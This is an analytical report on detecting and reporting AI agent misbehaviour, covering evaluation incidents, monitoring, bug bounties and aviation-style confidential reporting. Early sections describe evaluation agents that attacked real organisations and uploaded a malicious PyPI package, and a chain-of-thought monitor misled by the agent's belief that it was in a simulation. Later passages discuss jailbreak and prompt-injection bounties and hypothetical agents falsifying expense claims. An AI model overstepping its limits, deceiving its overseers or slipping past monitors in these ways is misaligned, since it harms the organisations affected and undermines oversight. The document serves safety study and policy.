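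These were tests, not ordinary deployment. Anthropic had told the models to break into a fictional target and said they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. The models ran without the safeguards Anthropic puts on its released products. No end user was there to notice anything strange, and a single run could last more than a day.

The people best placed to notice were therefore at the organisations the models had entered. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company had managed to contact two of the three, and that neither had detected the activity. Software did catch part of one incident. A model uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software, and PyPI's automatic security systems removed it after about an hour. But Anthropic did not find out that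 its model was responsible until it searched its records.

The earliest of the three incidents dated from April. The evidence had sat in the logs for about three months, and Anthropic found it within a day of starting to look. Anthropic accepts that monitoring the tests as they ran would have helped reveal the problem sooner. According to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, the UK's AI Security Institute also had no purpose-built monitoring to watch its tests in real time when agents exceeded their instructions there.

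The AI agent that Anthropic used to find the relevant transcripts in July overlooked a set from tests that also had internet access. Anthropic came across these in August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, an outside organisation. They contained a fourth incident, from January, which had gone unnoticed for about seven months.

Anthropic then searched a much larger set of roughly 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and selected 9.2 million transcripts, about 2% of the total. Claude read those and found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

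The search shows that automated monitoring can work at a scale people can't match. No group of people could have read 9.2 million transcripts in the time, let alone 481 million. The search is weaker evidence of how many incidents remain undiscovered. It found the four incidents again, but the people who designed it already knew about them, and Claude never saw the 98% of transcripts that the first scan set aside. The scan also looked for only one kind of misbehaviour, so it could have missed an agent that lied about its results without using the internet.

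### A monitor that believed the agent

Anthropic later tested whether its newer monitors would have caught the three incidents from July. Its live monitors, which can block an action as it happens, reliably caught them. But a set of monitors that read an agent's chain of thought after the event would have missed the PyPI incident, which Anthropic considers the most worrying of the three. The model, Claude Mythos 5, had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, and this reasoning led the monitors to treat the model's actions as having no real consequences.

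The model had not hidden its actions or erased anything, and all the evidence was in the transcript. The incident would therefore fit METR's description of one that routine monitoring could catch, but the monitor's assessment of the transcript was wrong.

Human analysts had made much the same mistake. In July Anthropic wrote that Claude had attacked real systems because it believed they were part of the exercise, and treated the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. After a longer investigation, Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning had been biased towards that belief despite considerable evidence against it, and that the company should not have relied so heavily on what the model said. The analysts and the monitor went wrong in the same way because they were reading the same text, and shared errors of this kind make a perfect overlap misleading.

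In one experiment, Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the individual tool results the model had received, without the reasoning that came before. The copies were much more likely to conclude that the systems were real. This suggests that a second monitor that sees only actions and results might catch cases in which an agent's reasoning misleads the first monitor. The second monitor would be worse at catching an agent that planned something harmful in writing and then carried it out in harmless-looking steps, so a developer would want both.

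### Hotlines for agents

Automated monitoring doesn't depend on a person being willing to report misbehaviour, but its alerts go to the company that runs it, which may keep them private. In September 2026, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective described an episode in which OpenAI's agents had written to outside websites. The researchers had found roughly 17,000 posts on a long-dormant German wiki for software developers. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged it had not publicly disclosed the episode and promised a framework for reporting such behaviour.

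Later that month, two new services offered a different route, letting an agent report another agent's suspected misbehaviour to someone outside. Euronews' *Got a rogue AI?* (2026) linked their launch to the year's run of incidents. Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety group Redwood Research, runs one of them, the AI Contact Hotline, and asks humans not to use it. The other is Agenthotline.ai.

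Having agents report one another makes most sense where many of them work together. An agent that receives another's output is placed much like frontline staff, and may be the only witness to a problem. Multiplayer.it's *Ora gli agenti IA possono segnalarsi tra loro e denunciare comportamenti pericolosi* points out that an agent can be wrong and that somebody could manipulate its reports, so people need to verify them. Agents can also share blind spots, since most run on one of three families of models. An agent may accept another's bad reasoning because it would have reasoned the same way.

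Deployers have a more practical objection, which is that an agent reporting on its work to someone outside the company may also send them customers' data. Unless the deployer has agreed to this, the report could itself be misbehaviour, even if it is accurate. An internal hotline would avoid that problem, but the company could ignore or suppress the report, as it could any other alert.

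## The case for paying outside finders

Users, staff and monitors can report a fault only after it occurs, and the rarest fault in the earlier arithmetic took 100 days on average to occur. A bug bounty pays outsiders to search for faults before then. Supporters argue that a skilled person can directly test the unusual conditions that trigger a rare fault.

### How a bounty works

Most bounties pay for security vulnerabilities. Anthropic runs one for its own products through HackerOne, a platform that connects companies with freelance security researchers.

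The company sets a *scope*, which defines what researchers may test and what the company will pay for. Under its May 2026 rules, Anthropic pays for vulnerabilities in its infrastructure and code, but not for physical break-ins, attacks that flood a service until it stops, or tricks played on employees. Under its rules of conduct, researchers may not break into other people's accounts, must stop once they have shown that a weakness exists, and must not tell anyone else about it without Anthropic's written permission.

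A researcher who follows the rules gets a *safe harbour*, the company's promise not to take legal action over the research. Without one, reporting a vulnerability can amount to confessing to a break-in. *Hacking for good* (Sridhar and Ng, 2021) cites a survey of 1,698 of HackerOne's top researchers. Nearly 25% had kept a vulnerability to themselves because the company had no disclosure policy and they feared liability.

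Payment depends on proof. Anthropic requires a working demonstration and steps its staff can repeat, and it may close theoretical reports from scanners or AI without paying. Rewards usually rise with severity. According to *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Google pays up to $20,000 for reports of AI faults, depending on the type of fault and the importance of the product.

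Anthropic pays only the first person to report a fault, and pays once for several faults with a single cause. A researcher can therefore spend weeks on a fault the company already knows about and earn nothing. In Sridhar and Ng's data, the median time to resolve a report was about 52 days, which gives other people plenty of time to find the same fault.

### What the rewards buy

Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner (2013), in *An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs*, examined three years of bounties for the Chrome and Firefox browsers. Google paid about $580,000 for 501 Chrome reports, roughly $1,160 each, and Mozilla paid about $570,000 for 190 Firefox reports, roughly $3,000 each. These reports accounted for 28% of the patched vulnerabilities in Chrome's security advisories and 24% of those in Firefox's.

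According to the study, as quoted by the technology news site Network Computing, rewards cost $485 a day for Chrome and $658 for Firefox, while one developer on a browser security team would cost around $500 a day. Each company got about a quarter of its fixes for roughly the price of one employee. The reward figures exclude the cost of checking reports, including invalid ones. Sridhar and Ng note that public programmes receive about ten times as many invalid reports as private, invitation-only ones.

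Most people who earned a reward from either browser programme earned only one. In *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2016) analysed data from 35 public programmes on HackerOne. They suggest this happens because each person has particular skills and habits, and eventually runs out of bugs that those skills suit.

In their model, the reward a researcher has accumulated in one programme grows with the number of finds, *k*, as *k*^1.40, but the chance of getting that far falls as *k*^−1.85. The expected payoff is the product of the two, so it falls as *k*^−0.45. By the tenth find it is about 35% of its value at the first, so it makes sense for the researcher to try another programme. Finds across a whole programme peak in the weeks after launch and then decline roughly as 1/*t*^0.4, where *t* is the programme's age, so a programme in its hundredth week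 would get finds at about 16% of its first-week rate.

Maillart and colleagues therefore advise companies to recruit new researchers rather than try to keep existing ones. In their data, a programme with twice as many researchers had slightly more than twice as many finds. This may overstate the effect of recruiting, because software with many bugs probably also attracts more researchers.

They also found that new programmes draw people away from old ones. Each launch coincided with about 1.2 fewer reports that month for an existing programme. Sridhar and Ng found no significant effect in a larger dataset, and suspect that the earlier result confuses cause and effect, since companies may launch programmes when existing ones are doing well. But that would make launches coincide with more reports for existing programmes, so it could mask a drop but not produce one. Sridhar and Ng's own estimates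 are also negative, though too imprecise to rule out zero. If every AI developer opened a bounty at once, they might well compete for the same people.

Sridhar and Ng's main finding is that higher rewards bring in few extra reports. They analysed more than 3,800 monthly observations of programmes on HackerOne between August 2014 and January 2020, and estimated that the price elasticity of valid reports was between 0.1 and 0.2 at the median. At 0.1, a 10% higher reward brings about 1% more reports. Doubling every reward would bring between 7% and 15% more, or one extra report every two to four months for the median programme, which received four valid reports a month.

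They could not measure how severe the bugs were, so they think the true elasticity is probably higher. HackerOne's programme managers told them that newcomers, who want experience and a reputation, care least about the size of the bounty, while the best researchers care more. Ng worked at HackerOne, which supplied the data and has an interest in showing that companies with small budgets can run bounties.

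All the programmes in the dataset paid cash, so the estimate says little about what happens when a company stops paying altogether.

### curl stops paying

The free data-transfer tool curl runs in phones, cars, televisions and online services. Its founder, Stenberg, estimates in *The pressure* that it has perhaps thirty billion installations. The project began offering a bounty for security vulnerabilities in April 2019, and over nearly seven years it paid more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed ones. For most of that time, over 15% of the reports were real vulnerabilities, but in 2025 the share fell below 5%.

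Language models fabricated many of the new reports. Stenberg (2026), in *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, describes one in which the faulty function did not exist, the crash did not happen, and the debugging session that supposedly demonstrated it was made up. The curl team still had to check such claims. Stenberg's *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025) describes a security team of seven experienced maintainers who were receiving three or four reports a week and needed anything from hours to several days to assess each one.

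Stenberg tried milder remedies first, according to LWN, a news site about Linux and free software. He made people declare whether they had used AI, and they stopped admitting it after three or four reports. He banned offenders, but they could open a new account the next day. Public shaming worked somewhat better, though not well enough.

Curl's bounty ended on 31 January 2026. TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop* quotes the notice in which the project blamed "too strong incentives to find and make up 'problems'" in bad faith. But money can't be the whole explanation, because HackerOne's figures showed that reports to other open-source projects that paid bounties, such as Ruby, Node and Rails, had stayed flat or declined slightly. Stenberg suspected that the reward was a large part of the problem, but didn't know why curl suffered more than the others.

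When curl stopped paying, it also moved its reporting from HackerOne to GitHub, the site where developers work on its code, and reports fell sharply. The team found GitHub's reporting tools inadequate and went back to HackerOne on 1 March, still without rewards. It then received more reports than before, and this time most were good. daily.dev's *High-Quality Chaos*, a summary of a post by Stenberg, puts the share of reports confirmed at 15% to 16%, about the same as before the flood.

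| Period | Cash reward | Reports | Confirmed vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Yes | About 2 a week | Over 15% in earlier years |
| 2025 | Yes | 3 or 4 a week | Below 5% |
| Spring 2026 | No | More than 1 a day | About 15% |

The better reports seem to be due to a change in tooling rather than the end of the bounty. When someone asked Stenberg what curl had done, he replied, posting as bagder, that "we changed nothing, the tooling changed". In October, Stenberg (2026) wrote in *ignore the slop* that made-up reports had practically disappeared since spring, although every one of the hundreds of recent reports had involved AI to some extent.

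Handling good reports exhausted the maintainers too. The project stopped accepting reports for all of July 2026 so that they could recover, and Stenberg (2026), in *What the bliss taught us*, called this possibly their best decision in a long while. Stenberg (2026) counted seven reports in the first week of August, one of them a confirmed vulnerability, which was fewer than the maintainers had feared. But in one stretch of October about ten arrived each day, according to Stenberg's *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*.

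The project then decided to handle all low- and medium-severity vulnerabilities in public, so that more people could help assess and fix them. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, accepts that this gives attackers slightly more time to exploit these vulnerabilities, and says he sees no way to avoid it.

### Rewards when reports cost nothing to write

Someone who cares only about money will submit a report if the chance of a reward, multiplied by its size, exceeds the cost of producing the report. The curl project paid roughly $1,150 per confirmed vulnerability, so a report with a 5% chance of success was worth an average of about $57 to its sender. That is poor pay for days of work but good pay for a few minutes with a language model. Even at a 1% chance, a report was worth about $11.50, so someone could profit from sending reports that were almost certainly wrong.

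The project's team has to assess the reports. If each one takes five hours, the team spends about 33 hours per confirmed vulnerability when 15% of reports are real, and 100 hours when 5% are. The rewards are no higher in the second case, so a comparison that counts only rewards would leave out the extra work.

curl's experience after March suggests that people will send plenty of reports without a financial reward. Some probably want credit or a chance to show what their tools can do, and both now take little effort to get. curl changed its reporting platform and its reward at the same time, and AI tools improved within weeks, so the effects of the three changes can't be separated. The case does show that a project can receive far more valid reports than its bounty ever brought in, without paying for them, yet leave its maintainers with less time.

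Bounties pay people to search for problems. Where AI has made searching easy, the scarce resource is the effort to assess reports and fix the problems they describe, so a company will get more for its money by paying for that work. Stenberg asks the businesses that rely on curl to pay for more developers.

People keep suggesting to curl's maintainer that the project charge a small fee for each report instead. He objects that international payments and refunds would create more work, and that a fee would put off some people with real findings. The second objection is more serious for AI agents, because a professional with fifty reports to send can treat the fee as a business expense, but an accounts clerk who has seen one strange expense claim won't bother paying to report it.

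Invented reports about agents could also be harder to dismiss than invented vulnerability reports. A maintainer can reject a vulnerability report if the function it names doesn't exist. But a false transcript of an agent deleting a folder describes something agents do, so the developer would have to check it against its own logs, if it has them and is allowed to read them.

### What AI developers pay for

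OpenAI (2026) opened a public Safety Bug Bounty on 25 March for risks that don't count as security vulnerabilities. In the category for agents, OpenAI pays for prompt injection if the researcher can make the attack work at least 50% of the time. It also pays if one of its agents performs a disallowed action on OpenAI's own website at scale, or "some potentially harmful action not listed above". Reports of these unlisted actions must show plausible and material harm.

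An agent's unprompted misbehaviour is therefore in scope if it is harmful enough. A coding agent that wipes a customer's live database would seem to qualify. An expense agent that splits one hotel bill and lies about it probably would not, unless someone showed that the same behaviour does serious damage elsewhere. SecurityWeek reports that the programme covers products such as the Atlas browser and OpenAI's coding agent, Codex.

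According to the forum post, the researcher must show that a partly reproducible problem is "not a one-off fluke", which makes the bounty less suited to someone who has seen a fault only once. When the author checked, OpenAI had rewarded six vulnerabilities, and the average payment over the previous three months was $250, the minimum. The author thinks there were few rewards most likely because the systems are already fairly robust, but adds that few people may know about the programme, or that OpenAI may be judging reports strictly. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right because OpenAI doesn't publish which reports it accepts and why.

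Anthropic's public bounty, by contrast, excludes "model content and responses", including hallucinations and jailbreaks (ways of getting a model past its safety rules). People who find such problems can email the company, but the rules mention no reward for doing so. In Claude Code, its coding agent, Anthropic, treats a way around the permission prompt, which asks the user before the agent runs a command, as a vulnerability because the prompt is part of the code. But if the user has switched on automatic acceptance of edits and the agent changes a file that another program then runs, Anthropic holds the user responsible. On this reading, Anthropic would pay nothing for a report of an agent that stayed within its permissions but did something its user would have forbidden.

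According to the forum post, Google rewards reports of "rogue actions" by its AI systems that clearly harm security, but not reports of hallucinations or content that breaks its policies.

The largest sums go to people who break safeguards on purpose. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 for one prompt that would get the model to answer five questions about dangerous biology. Anthropic has run similar contests for invited researchers, and *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* describes one that also offered up to $25,000. The forum post puts Anthropic's current maximum at $35,000. Bounties suit these contests because the developer can specify in advance exactly what counts as success, and a claim takes minutes to check. A developer can't write such a specification for misbehaviour it hasn't thought of.

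### Safe harbours and a wider scope

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) calls for developers to accept a much broader range of reports. It argues that developers' own tests and hired testers miss flaws that outsiders would find, and that outsiders often have neither legal protection nor a proper place to report them. As a result, according to Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI’s Flaws* (2025), people usually either email the developer about a flaw and hear nothing more about it, or denounce the company on social media.

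Longpre and colleagues make three proposals. People would describe flaws on a standard form and follow agreed rules while testing. Developers would run disclosure programmes modelled on bug bounties but covering safety and trustworthiness as well as security, and would offer safe harbours to people who test in good faith. A shared body would pass each report to everyone it affects. Longpre and Appel explain in their summary, *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, that a flaw in one system often turns up in similar systems, so a report that reaches only one developer may leave the others exposed.

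The argument for safe harbours is convincing, partly because a developer gives up little by promising not to sue. Many companies' terms of service forbid reverse engineering or automated data collection, and a careful test of an AI system may involve both. Longpre and colleagues also ask for protection against account bans, which matter a great deal to someone whose research or job depends on access to a model. In its safe harbour, Anthropic promises only not to take legal action. The safe harbour also covers vulnerability research under a policy that excludes model behaviour, so it's doubtful that someone testing whether an agent lies could rely on it.

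A safe harbour is less useful to people who weren't testing anything. An employee who sees an agent falsify a claim at work usually hasn't broken the developer's terms. The employee is more likely to worry that the employer will object to internal records leaving the company, and the developer's promise doesn't bind the employer.

Widening the scope would also create more work for the people who assess reports. The curl project accepts a fairly narrow class of reports about one piece of software and still can't keep up. A programme that invited reports of every kind of safety flaw in a system with hundreds of millions of users would need far more staff, or software that could sort the reports reliably. Standard forms would help, but assessing a report would still take more work than writing one.

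### Rare behaviour is hard to reproduce

Organisations that run security bounties ask finders to demonstrate the vulnerability, because most work every time once somebody knows the steps. Agents are less predictable because the same model can respond differently to the same request.

Two equally rare faults can differ in how easily a finder can reproduce them. An agent might split a hotel bill whenever the expense system returns a particular error, which happens in one session in 10,000. Someone who discovers this trigger can produce the split on demand and pass any test of reproducibility. Another agent might have a one in 10,000 chance of splitting a bill in any session, for no visible reason. A researcher would then need about 6,900 attempts for an even chance of seeing the split once. At ten cents an attempt, that would cost $690, well above the average payment in OpenAI's programme,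 and the researcher still couldn't reproduce the split on demand.

The two faults look the same to the clerk who finds the split bill, and they do equal harm. But a bounty that requires a demonstration can pay only for the first. Even with that fault, the person who runs into it probably won't know that the error message matters. A developer could pass such sightings to paid researchers and reward the researchers for finding the trigger, which would use the skills of both the researchers and the people who notice the faults.

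The forum post argues that OpenAI's 50% threshold is far too high, because a fault that appears once can still do serious damage. This seems especially true of prompt injection. If an attack works 5% of the time, an attacker who emails it to 1,000 people's agents can expect to hijack 50 of them.

Longpre and Appel suggest a better rule for flaws in a system's outputs, which is to report how often the flaw appears across relevant prompts. A researcher who runs the same task 300 times has about a 95% chance of seeing a fault that occurs in 1% of runs. That is easy enough with a chatbot, but an agent's task may take an hour and need a fresh copy of a company's database each time, so even this standard would exclude most non-professionals.

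### Searching and stumbling

In November 2026 curl received the results of a scan by Anthropic, which uses AI to search important open-source software for vulnerabilities. Stenberg (2026) reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the scan listed 45 vulnerabilities. The curl team confirmed five, all of low severity, and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Three were not bugs, and the proposed fix for the remaining one would have introduced the vulnerability it was meant to remove.

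Stenberg complained more about the relevance of the AI's findings than about their accuracy. He writes that AI tends to find problems no user has ever run into, whereas users report that they did something and curl responded in a way they didn't want. Many of the AI's findings were unlikely to matter in practice.

In security, a strange sequence of steps can matter even if no ordinary user would try it, because an attacker will. But when there is no attacker, an agent that deletes files only after forty bizarre instructions in a row does no harm if nobody gives it those instructions. A researcher's discovery shows that an agent can misbehave, but the developer also needs to know how often it does so in ordinary work, and a researcher who went looking for the misbehaviour can't tell them that.

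Researchers also search where they have access. Anyone can install curl on a laptop, but few outsiders can quickly set up a hospital's records system with realistic patients and staff. Researchers seeking bounties are therefore likely to find faults in browsers and coding tools long before they find faults in systems used on hospital wards. Among agent faults, prompt injection is best suited to bounties because real attackers would look for it too.

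### Paying people to provoke misbehaviour

Help Net Security's *Make OpenAI's models misbehave and earn a reward* states the incentive in its title. In a security bounty, the researcher's job is to provoke the fault. A security flaw exists whoever finds it, but when an agent misbehaves, the provocation may be part of the cause. A researcher could tell an agent that missing a deadline would ruin the company, hide the legitimate way to finish the task, leave a forbidden one open, and keep trying until the agent took it. The result might still be worth knowing about, but it would be a poor guide to how the agent behaves in routine work for an accounts department.

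People need little encouragement to provoke agents into misbehaving. Many of the alerts from OpenAI's internal monitor came from employees who were trying to do this. A developer can guard against reports of provoked misbehaviour by asking for the full instructions and log, then running the task again with neutral wording. If the misbehaviour disappears, the report is better evidence of the wording's effect than of how the agent behaves in ordinary use.

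Rewards inside a workplace could do more damage, because the agent there handles real money and records. If an employer paid 50 euros for every split hotel bill reported, staff would have a reason to give the agent bills above the cap to see whether it split them. Paying only for the first report of each fault, as bug bounties do, removes most of that temptation.

It also removes the reason to send a second report. Duplicates are a nuisance to a security team, which needs only one working demonstration to fix a hole, but their number helps a developer judge how common a kind of misbehaviour is. The developer could pay for the first report and count the rest, but later reporters would need some reason besides money to write in.

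## The case for confidential reporting without blame

NASA runs the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) for American aviation. Pilots aren't paid for reporting a mistake to it, but a report can spare them a penalty if the mistake broke a rule. Supporters of confidential reporting want to copy this arrangement for AI, with reports going to a body that can't punish the people who send them and won't reveal their names.

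### A warning that stayed inside one airline

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 was approaching Dulles airport in Virginia in poor visibility. The crew misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended to 1,800 feet before reaching the part of the approach where that altitude was safe. The aircraft hit a mountaintop, killing everyone on board.

Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. According to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), that airline told its own pilots, but no system existed to pass such details to pilots elsewhere.

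The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which enforces civil aviation rules, started a voluntary reporting programme in April 1975. It soon decided that more people would report if the reports went to an organisation that didn't enforce the rules. It signed an agreement with NASA that August, and NASA began taking reports in April 1976. The FAA funds the system, but NASA cannot fine pilots or suspend their licences.

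### What happens to a pilot's report

Gabriel Accascina, a pilot and former United Nations official, describes one of his own reports in CircleID's *Safe for Whom?* (2026). Another radio call had blocked part of a controller's message. He thought the controller had cleared him to enter restricted airspace, when the instruction was to stay out, and he flew through a corner of it. Nothing came of it, but the same garbled message might have worse results on a busier day.

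The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out the rules. Every report has an identity strip with the reporter's details. NASA first looks for reports of crimes and accidents, which it passes to the authorities with names attached. For any other report, NASA can use the strip to contact the reporter with questions. It then date-stamps the strip, returns it without keeping a copy, and deletes anything else that could identify the people involved. The FAA promises not to ask NASA for their identities, and its 2021 rules state that NASA has never breached confidentiality.

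The stamped strip is the pilot's only proof of having reported. If the FAA learns of the violation from another source, it can still investigate and record a finding. But it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence if four conditions hold:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence.
- The FAA has not found the pilot in violation of its rules in the previous five years.
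- The pilot reported it within ten days of the violation, or of when they knew or should have known about it.

According to NASA, the analysts who read the reports include active and retired pilots, retired controllers and retired mechanics. When they see a hazard, they alert an organisation that can deal with it. In February 2026 they received 8,846 reports and issued 36 alerts, 13 of them about airport facilities or procedures. That is about one alert for every 250 reports, which is close to the system's lifetime rate. Since it began, more than 2.3 million reports have led to over 8,150 alerts.

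Most reports therefore don't trigger an alert, but NASA puts many of them, without names, in a public database and prints excerpts in a monthly newsletter that gets more than 1.5 million reads a year. Pilots can now learn from a near miss at another airline, which the TWA crew couldn't do.

### What the waiver adds

Confidentiality means that reporting a violation doesn't make punishment more likely. The waiver also gives the pilot something to gain. If the FAA has a chance *q* of discovering the violation anyway, and the penalty would be *L*, the waiver is worth *q* × *L* on average. A pilot who sees a 20% chance of discovery and expects a 30-day suspension would avoid losing an average of six days of flying. If nobody else could ever find out, the waiver is worth nothing, and the pilot has only goodwill as a reason to report.

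The waiver is valuable partly because controllers and radar operators also observe pilots' actions. A promise of immunity would give a company much less reason to report AI incidents that are recorded only in its own logs.

Barach and Small (2000), in *Reporting and preventing medical mishaps*, call limited immunity a powerful incentive to report, and note that reporting in aviation fell markedly when trust between the parties broke down. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Shields Voluntary Safety Reports*, describes an October order from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) that protects certain safety information shared by industry groups to encourage more voluntary reporting.

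### Why near misses are useful

Barach and Small, two anaesthetists, wanted to know what hospitals could learn from reporting systems in other fields. They searched the literature from 1966 to 1999, interviewed people who ran such systems, and reviewed 25 systems in fields such as aviation, nuclear power and petrochemicals. They defined a near miss as an event that differs from a harmful one only in its outcome.

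Barach and Small estimate that near misses are 3 to 300 times as common as harmful events, which gives analysts enough cases to look for patterns. Near misses are also easier to study, because people have less reason to fear legal action when nobody has been hurt. They can show both what caused a problem and how someone recovered from it. Investigators of near misses are also less prone to hindsight bias, which leads people who know that a disaster followed to think those involved should have seen it coming.

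People involved in a near miss also survive to explain it. The crew who missed the mountain could say how they had understood the clearance, whereas the TWA crew had died. *The Safety Action Feedback and Engagement (SAFE) Loop* (2025), a paper on hospital reporting, adds that first-hand witnesses can describe the conditions that led to an incident before people forget them. Memory matters less with an agent, because its log may record every command, but the log won't show why an employee found a false summary convincing.

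Barach and Small concluded that successful systems offer reporters as much immunity as is practical, keep reports confidential, have independent experts analyse them, and give reporters quick and useful feedback. These systems also make reporting easy and have lasting support from leaders. The list is plausible, but it comes mostly from established systems and the people who ran them. Without a comparison group of systems that failed, it's hard to know which features led to success.

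Barach and Small also distinguish confidential reports from anonymous ones. Nobody can call an anonymous reporter to ask what happened next, and some anonymous reports may be unreliable, but they think a new system may need to accept them until people trust it. ASRS has much of the benefit of both kinds, because NASA knows the reporter's name at first and then discards it.

### Near misses don't predict accidents at a fixed rate

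*Retrospective record review in proactive patient safety work* traces the idea that many small incidents precede each serious one to H. W. Heinrich's work on accidents in the 1930s. Heinrich drew the relationship as a pyramid, with the many minor events at the bottom and the few serious ones at the top. People can easily mistake the proportions for a law and use near misses to forecast accidents.

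Near-miss reports are a poor basis for estimating the number of harmful events. Barach and Small give a range of 3 to 300 near misses per harmful event, so 300 near misses could correspond to anywhere from one to 100 harmful events. The number of reports also depends on reporting habits. The Aviation Safety Reporting System received a little over 30,000 reports a year when Barach and Small wrote, and now generally receives more than 10,000 a month. Flying is very unlikely to have become four times as dangerous, but pilots can now file online, and organisations can forward copies of their internal reports.

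A stable ratio still wouldn't show that preventing small events prevents large ones, because the two may have different causes. An employer could stop its agent from splitting hotel bills and be just as likely to lose a database. The near miss before the TWA crash was valuable because the same misunderstanding at the same place caused both events. A report of a small event that shares its cause with a large one is more useful than hundreds that only add to a count.

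Near misses with agents will often share a cause with more serious incidents, since the outcome can depend on the agent's permissions. Suppose an agent reacts to an error message by trying to delete a folder. If it can only read files, the command fails and the employee sees a puzzling message. At another company, where the agent can also delete files, the same command destroys its records. A report from the first company's employee could protect the second company, but only if the employee recognises the failed command as a warning.

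### A near miss can look like a success

People often don't recognise near misses as warnings. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students, NASA employees and NASA contractors to rate a project manager. Depending on the version, the manager's decisions had led to a successful mission, a near miss or a failure. Participants gave similar ratings after a near miss and a success, and both differed significantly from the ratings after a failure. NASA staff and contractors, who work around dangerous technology, were as prone to this as students.

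A second set of experiments tested whether near misses change what people do next. In one, all participants saw the same data on failures, but only one group also read a final paragraph about near misses (Dillon and Tinsley, supplement). That group was more likely to choose the riskier option.

That choice could be sensible if surviving several near misses is evidence that the danger is smaller than it seemed. Dillon and Tinsley considered this explanation, but their analysis suggests people felt safer without necessarily lowering their estimate of the probability of failure. Better statistics alone might therefore not correct the mistake.

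*Interpreting Near Misses*, from AIHA, an association of workplace health specialists, argues that safety professionals are almost the only people who routinely see near misses as warnings. Most people have never had a serious accident, so their experience suggests that precautions are unnecessary.

Staff may not recognise an event as worth reporting, which is a serious problem for a system that depends on voluntary reports. Immunity does nothing to solve it, because fear isn't what stops these reports. An employee who deletes two false lines that an agent added to an expense claim may conclude that checking works and carry on, seeing nothing to report. A form that asks for "near misses" relies on staff to classify the event correctly. It would probably work better to ask whether they had to stop, undo or correct something the agent did, since they can answer that without deciding how bad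 it might have been.

### Error, shortcut and recklessness

In a *just culture*, people can admit honest mistakes without punishment but still answer for reckless conduct. In a newsletter from GAJSC (2025), a safety group for private flying, a former head of air traffic services describes how controllers and technicians in such a culture could admit unintentional errors and raise concerns without fearing for their performance reviews. Barach and Small take the idea from the psychologist James Reason, who considers a just culture one of four parts of a good safety culture, along with reporting, flexibility and learning.

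An error is something a person did not mean to do, or a judgement that turned out to be wrong. Recklessness means knowing about a serious risk and taking it without a good reason. A useful test is whether a colleague with the same training and information might have done the same thing. If so, punishing one person will do little to prevent the error from happening again. The test also focuses on what the person knew at the time instead of how badly things turned out.

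A shortcut falls between the two. Someone knowingly breaks a rule but believes the risk is small, perhaps because everyone else does it. Many versions of just culture call for coaching, or for changing a rule that makes the work too hard. The FAA's waiver is stricter. It covers only inadvertent violations, so a pilot who deliberately skips a check to save time loses the waiver, however common the habit is.

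The same distinctions apply to people who work with agents. An employee who approves a claim because the agent's summary looked convincing has made an error. Someone who uses an unapproved agent because the approved one is slow has taken a shortcut. Someone who turns off every confirmation prompt after the agent has already emptied a colleague's folder is being reckless. The agent did the damage in each case, but the employer needs to respond differently to each.

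### Hospitals copy the design

Medicine was an obvious place to try the aviation model, because at least half of hospitals' adverse events went unreported, according to estimates cited by Barach and Small. In 2000, NASA agreed to develop a Patient Safety Reporting System for the US Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs hospitals for military veterans. Like ASRS, the system was voluntary and confidential, and it let staff report to a body outside their own organisation.

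NASA could bring its neutrality and methods to hospitals, but not the FAA's waiver. The FAA can waive a pilot's penalty because it imposes that penalty itself. Medical staff face threats from several sources, and Barach and Small list malpractice claims, suspension of a licence, loss of a job and trouble for colleagues. Neither NASA nor the department could promise that a state licensing board would overlook a nurse's mistake. Barach and Small point to Australia and New Zealand, where stronger legal protection for reporters had helped reporting systems gain acceptance.

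NASA also runs a confidential system for American railways, and says that healthcare, firefighting, construction and cybersecurity have developed their own versions. The idea is popular, but that doesn't show that these versions improve safety. Woodier (2023), a doctoral thesis drawing on 125 articles about healthcare and 108 about other safety-critical industries, found that healthcare still lacked effective ways to manage near misses. Definitions varied, organisations concentrated on incidents that had caused harm, and there was no evidence that learning had improved patient safety.

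The evidence for ASRS itself is better but still indirect. NASA says the system contributed to the "sterile cockpit" rule of 1981, which bans non-essential activity during critical parts of a flight, and to the development of collision-warning equipment. But aircraft, training and air traffic control all improved over the same decades, and NASA accepts that nobody can know how many accidents the reports prevented. At most, the record shows that people file a great many reports when they are protected, and that some of those reports lead to changes.

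### Proposals for AI

Shrishak (2023), a senior fellow at the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, argues that AI needs a voluntary, confidential and non-punitive system for reporting near misses, modelled on aviation's, with incentives for developers, designers and deployers to use it. Catalogues built from news reports record incidents too late to prevent them. The University of North Dakota's *What the AI industry could learn from airlines on safety* (2025) also recommends aviation's protections for people who file reports. It adds that airlines analyse recorder data from every flight, so they don't depend on reports alone.

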